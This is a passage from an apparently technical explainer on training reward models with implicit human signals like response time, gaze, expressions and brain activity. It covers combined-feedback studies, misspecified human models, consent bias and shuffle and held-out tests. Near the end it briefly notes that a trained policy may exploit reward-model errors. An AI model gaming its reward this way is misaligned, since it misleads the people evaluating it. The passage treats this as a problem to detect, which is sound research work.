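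Developers can train a decoder on people who gave both choices and signals, then use it to label new pairs that have only signals, much as IFLLM's predicted choices served as training labels. Such labels may be cheap but contain little information. If the decoder matches raters' choices 64% of the time and its mistakes are random, developers need about 13 predicted labels to replace one real choice on a close pair (1/0.28² ≈ 12.8). At 80% accuracy, they need about three.

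Using the decoder to label enough new data can average out momentary noise. If the data come from many new people, this may also dilute the original raters' tastes, though the decoder will have learned some of them. It can't remove a bias in the decoder's training labels.

### Experiments that combine kinds of feedback

Most experiments that combine several kinds of feedback simulate the people and use games or robots, where researchers know the true reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten environments and simulated six kinds of explicit feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and then averaged the six models' scores.

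Averaging reward models trained on different kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the average did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain reward models didn't solve this. Noise reduced the accuracy of ratings and comparisons more than that of scores for groups of situations.

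Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed. In one environment agreement was high but the policy was poor, and in another the policy was nearly expert although agreement was low.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, used a more principled method than averaging. They assumed that one hidden reward explains all the feedback, and wrote a separate formula for how that reward produces comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and "stops", where a person halts the program. If R is the reward and D₁, D₂ and so on are the kinds of feedback, then

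$$P(R \mid D_1, D_2, \dots) \propto P(R)\,P(D_1 \mid R)\,P(D_2 \mid R)\cdots$$

This beat averaging separately trained reward models in all four environments where the researchers compared them. Part of the advantage of using several kinds of feedback came from having more data. With the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous-control tasks, but in simple grid mazes one informative kind often did better.

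They then corrupted one kind of feedback without telling the model. With corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance, while models trained on a single corrupted kind fell to as little as 10%. Corrupted demonstrations did much more harm, reducing the combined model to between 38% and 50% in two mazes. Corrupting all four kinds at once was about equally bad. Each maze had only one demonstration, but the model treated the demonstrator as more reliable than they were, and 64 sound comparisons, 64 sound ratings and 256 sound stops didn't make up for that mistake.

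Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors in different kinds of feedback are independent once we know the reward. The simulation largely guarantees this, but the errors in one rater's choice, gaze and smile would not be independent. If the correlation c between two signals' errors is really 0.8 and we assume it is 0, we expect the second signal to halve the error variance, but it removes only a tenth. A shared bias is worse, because each added signal makes the model more confident in the biased estimate.

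*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses the same independence assumption but adds that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is informative too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thinks stopping is better than any correction they could make. A user who abandons an answer instead of editing it may consider it beyond repair, or may be busy.

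### When the model of the person is wrong

Interpreting a signal requires a model of how preferences produce it, and that model will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when a reward is inferred from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward. However, the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

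Under an extra condition, the researchers proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that if raising the reward for something has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action likely again. They also collected demonstrations of a moon-landing game from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers made the model more like the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

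This is encouraging, but the game had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad. Dwell time may not meet the condition either. Readers may linger over very bad answers because they are confusing and over very good ones because they are interesting. Long dwell times could therefore be likely at both extremes and unlikely in between.

How much to trust each signal is a separate problem. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, put a reliability coefficient β into the choice formula, σ(β(r_A − r_B)), and estimated it separately for each kind of feedback. They found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

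Suppose, for example, that a rater's click favours A and is right 80% of the time, while a facial-expression decoder favours B and is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are 4 × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or a probability of 73%. If we wrongly assume the decoder is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 17% and we pick B. If we assume it is no better than guessing, we get 80%, which is slightly too high but still favours A.

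Ghosal and colleagues estimated people's reliability by giving them known goals and measuring how well their feedback matched those goals. In a study of seven people, using these estimates improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give. It made no difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. In simulations, fitting the reliability coefficient, β, partly compensated for short-sightedness, but not for optimism about how likely good outcomes are. A preference for longer answers seems similar to optimism, because a reliability coefficient can reduce the influence of biased choices but can't correct their direction.

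A developer can learn more from the same signal by making stronger assumptions. However, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that a more restrictive model of feedback reduces the error we can measure but, if the model is wrong, increases the error we can't. For example, the drift-diffusion weights recover average utility from anonymous choices only by assuming an exact formula for response times. Collecting another kind of feedback also narrows down the possible rewards, and it doesn't add to the unmeasured error as long as the model of that feedback is sound.

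### Which signals reach which errors

The table shows what these arguments imply for the main signals and includes two explicit alternatives for comparison. "Can reduce" means a reduction is possible in principle. For several signals, nobody has yet demonstrated one with language-model answers.

| Signal | Momentary noise | Rater idiosyncrasy | Shared bias | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater chooses again | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Memory of the first choice |
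| Another rater chooses | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | None of a new kind |
| Response time | Can reduce, by showing weak preferences | Shows its strength but doesn't remove it | Can strengthen it | Reading speed, caution, breaks |
| Gaze and mouse movement | Can reduce, by showing unread text | No effect | Can reduce it if skipped text is the cause | Layout, answer length, tracking errors |
| Face and voice | Can reduce slightly | No effect | No effect | Differences in expression, reactions to something else |
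| Brain activity | Can reduce, for example after a wrong click | No effect | No effect | Calibration to one person, delay, boredom |
| Copying and editing | Can reduce | Reduces with many users | Can reduce it if users have tested the answer | Kind of task, inclination to act |
| Follow-up messages | Can reduce | Reduces with many users | Can reduce it if users report results | Misread messages, unrepresentative complaints |

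Only three of the implicit signals could reduce shared bias, and each depends on information other than how much the rater liked the answer. Gaze can show what the rater missed, and users' later reports and actions can reflect what happened when they followed the advice.

### Richer recordings from fewer people

Recording more about each rater usually means recruiting fewer raters, which can increase the total error. In the wine example, the invented variances were 1 for idiosyncrasy and 4 for momentary noise. If a hundred people each judge a pair once, the error variance of their average is 5/100 = 0.05. If a session with an eye tracker costs ten times as much as an ordinary judgment, the same budget pays for ten people. Even if the recordings removed all the momentary noise, the error variance would be 1/10 = 0.10, twice as much. With these numbers, eye tracking is worthwhile only if a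 session costs less than five times as much as an ordinary judgment.

Detailed recordings also give a model more features that can match a few raters' preferences by coincidence. Suppose some of six raters like bulleted steps and the others don't, and a developer records 50 unrelated yes-or-no features of each person's behaviour. There is an 80% chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the two groups. With 60 raters, the chance is practically zero. Recording each of the six for another hour doesn't help, because features such as posture or habitual mouse speed stay the same.

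An eye tracker may produce a million measurements from 24 people, but the sample size for estimating what people in general like is still 24.

### People who refuse to be recorded

Many people will click on the better answer but won't let a company film their face or record their brain activity. If the people who refuse want different things from a chatbot than those who agree, the remaining raters are a biased sample.

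Suppose 40% of users dislike answers that draw on stored facts about them. If 20% of these users agree to webcam recording, compared with 60% of the others, only about 18% of the people recorded will dislike such answers. The reward model will learn that these answers are much more popular than they are, and recording more people at the same consent rates won't correct this.

Technical requirements also exclude some people. Phone users have no mouse cursor to track, and blind people who use screen readers have no reading gaze. They may prefer different layouts and answer lengths from the people the equipment can record.

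A sensible precaution is to ask every rater for comparisons and make recording optional, with the same pay for those who refuse. The developer can then check whether raters who refuse choose differently from those who consent, and give more weight to consenting raters from groups that seldom consent. The weighting works only if some people in those groups do consent and resemble those who don't. It also can't recover the views of people who leave the project when they hear about the camera.

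### Tests that tell the cases apart

The easiest test is to shuffle the signal. A developer randomly reassigns the recordings among pairs, retrains the same reward model, and checks whether the gain disappears. Two versions of this test are useful. Shuffling across all raters removes all the information in the signal, so any remaining gain comes from the extra layers or the change in training. Shuffling within each rater's own pairs preserves information about who the rater is. If the gain remains after this shuffle but not after the full one, the signal mainly helped by identifying the rater. Both shuffles should swap recordings only among pairs with answers of similar length. Otherwise, an effect of length may look like a useful signal.

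For a held-out-rater test, the developer has to keep all of each held-out person's conversations and recordings out of training, feature selection and decoder calibration. The number of held-out people matters more than the number of pairs, because a thousand pairs from three people can't show how much people vary.

A developer can test whether a signal detects momentary noise by having raters judge some pairs again several days later. If they change 40% of their slow choices but only 20% of their fast ones, response time helps identify unreliable labels. Repeating about 80 slow choices and 80 fast ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The developer can also check whether the corrected reward model predicts the second choices better than an ordinary one. Repeating the judgments won't reveal stable tastes and biases, because they affect both choices.

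Detecting shared bias requires a check that doesn't depend on the raters' impressions. Experts can verify facts, programmers can run code, and researchers can plant mistakes or add padding to an answer without changing its content. The check should cover answers from a policy trained with the signal, because the policy may learn to exploit errors that never appeared in the original pairs. It should also cover answers from a policy trained on ordinary comparisons from as many new raters as the recording budget would have paid for. If new raters prefer the policy trained with the signal but experts find more mistakes in its answers, the signal has probably helped the reward model learn the raters' bias.
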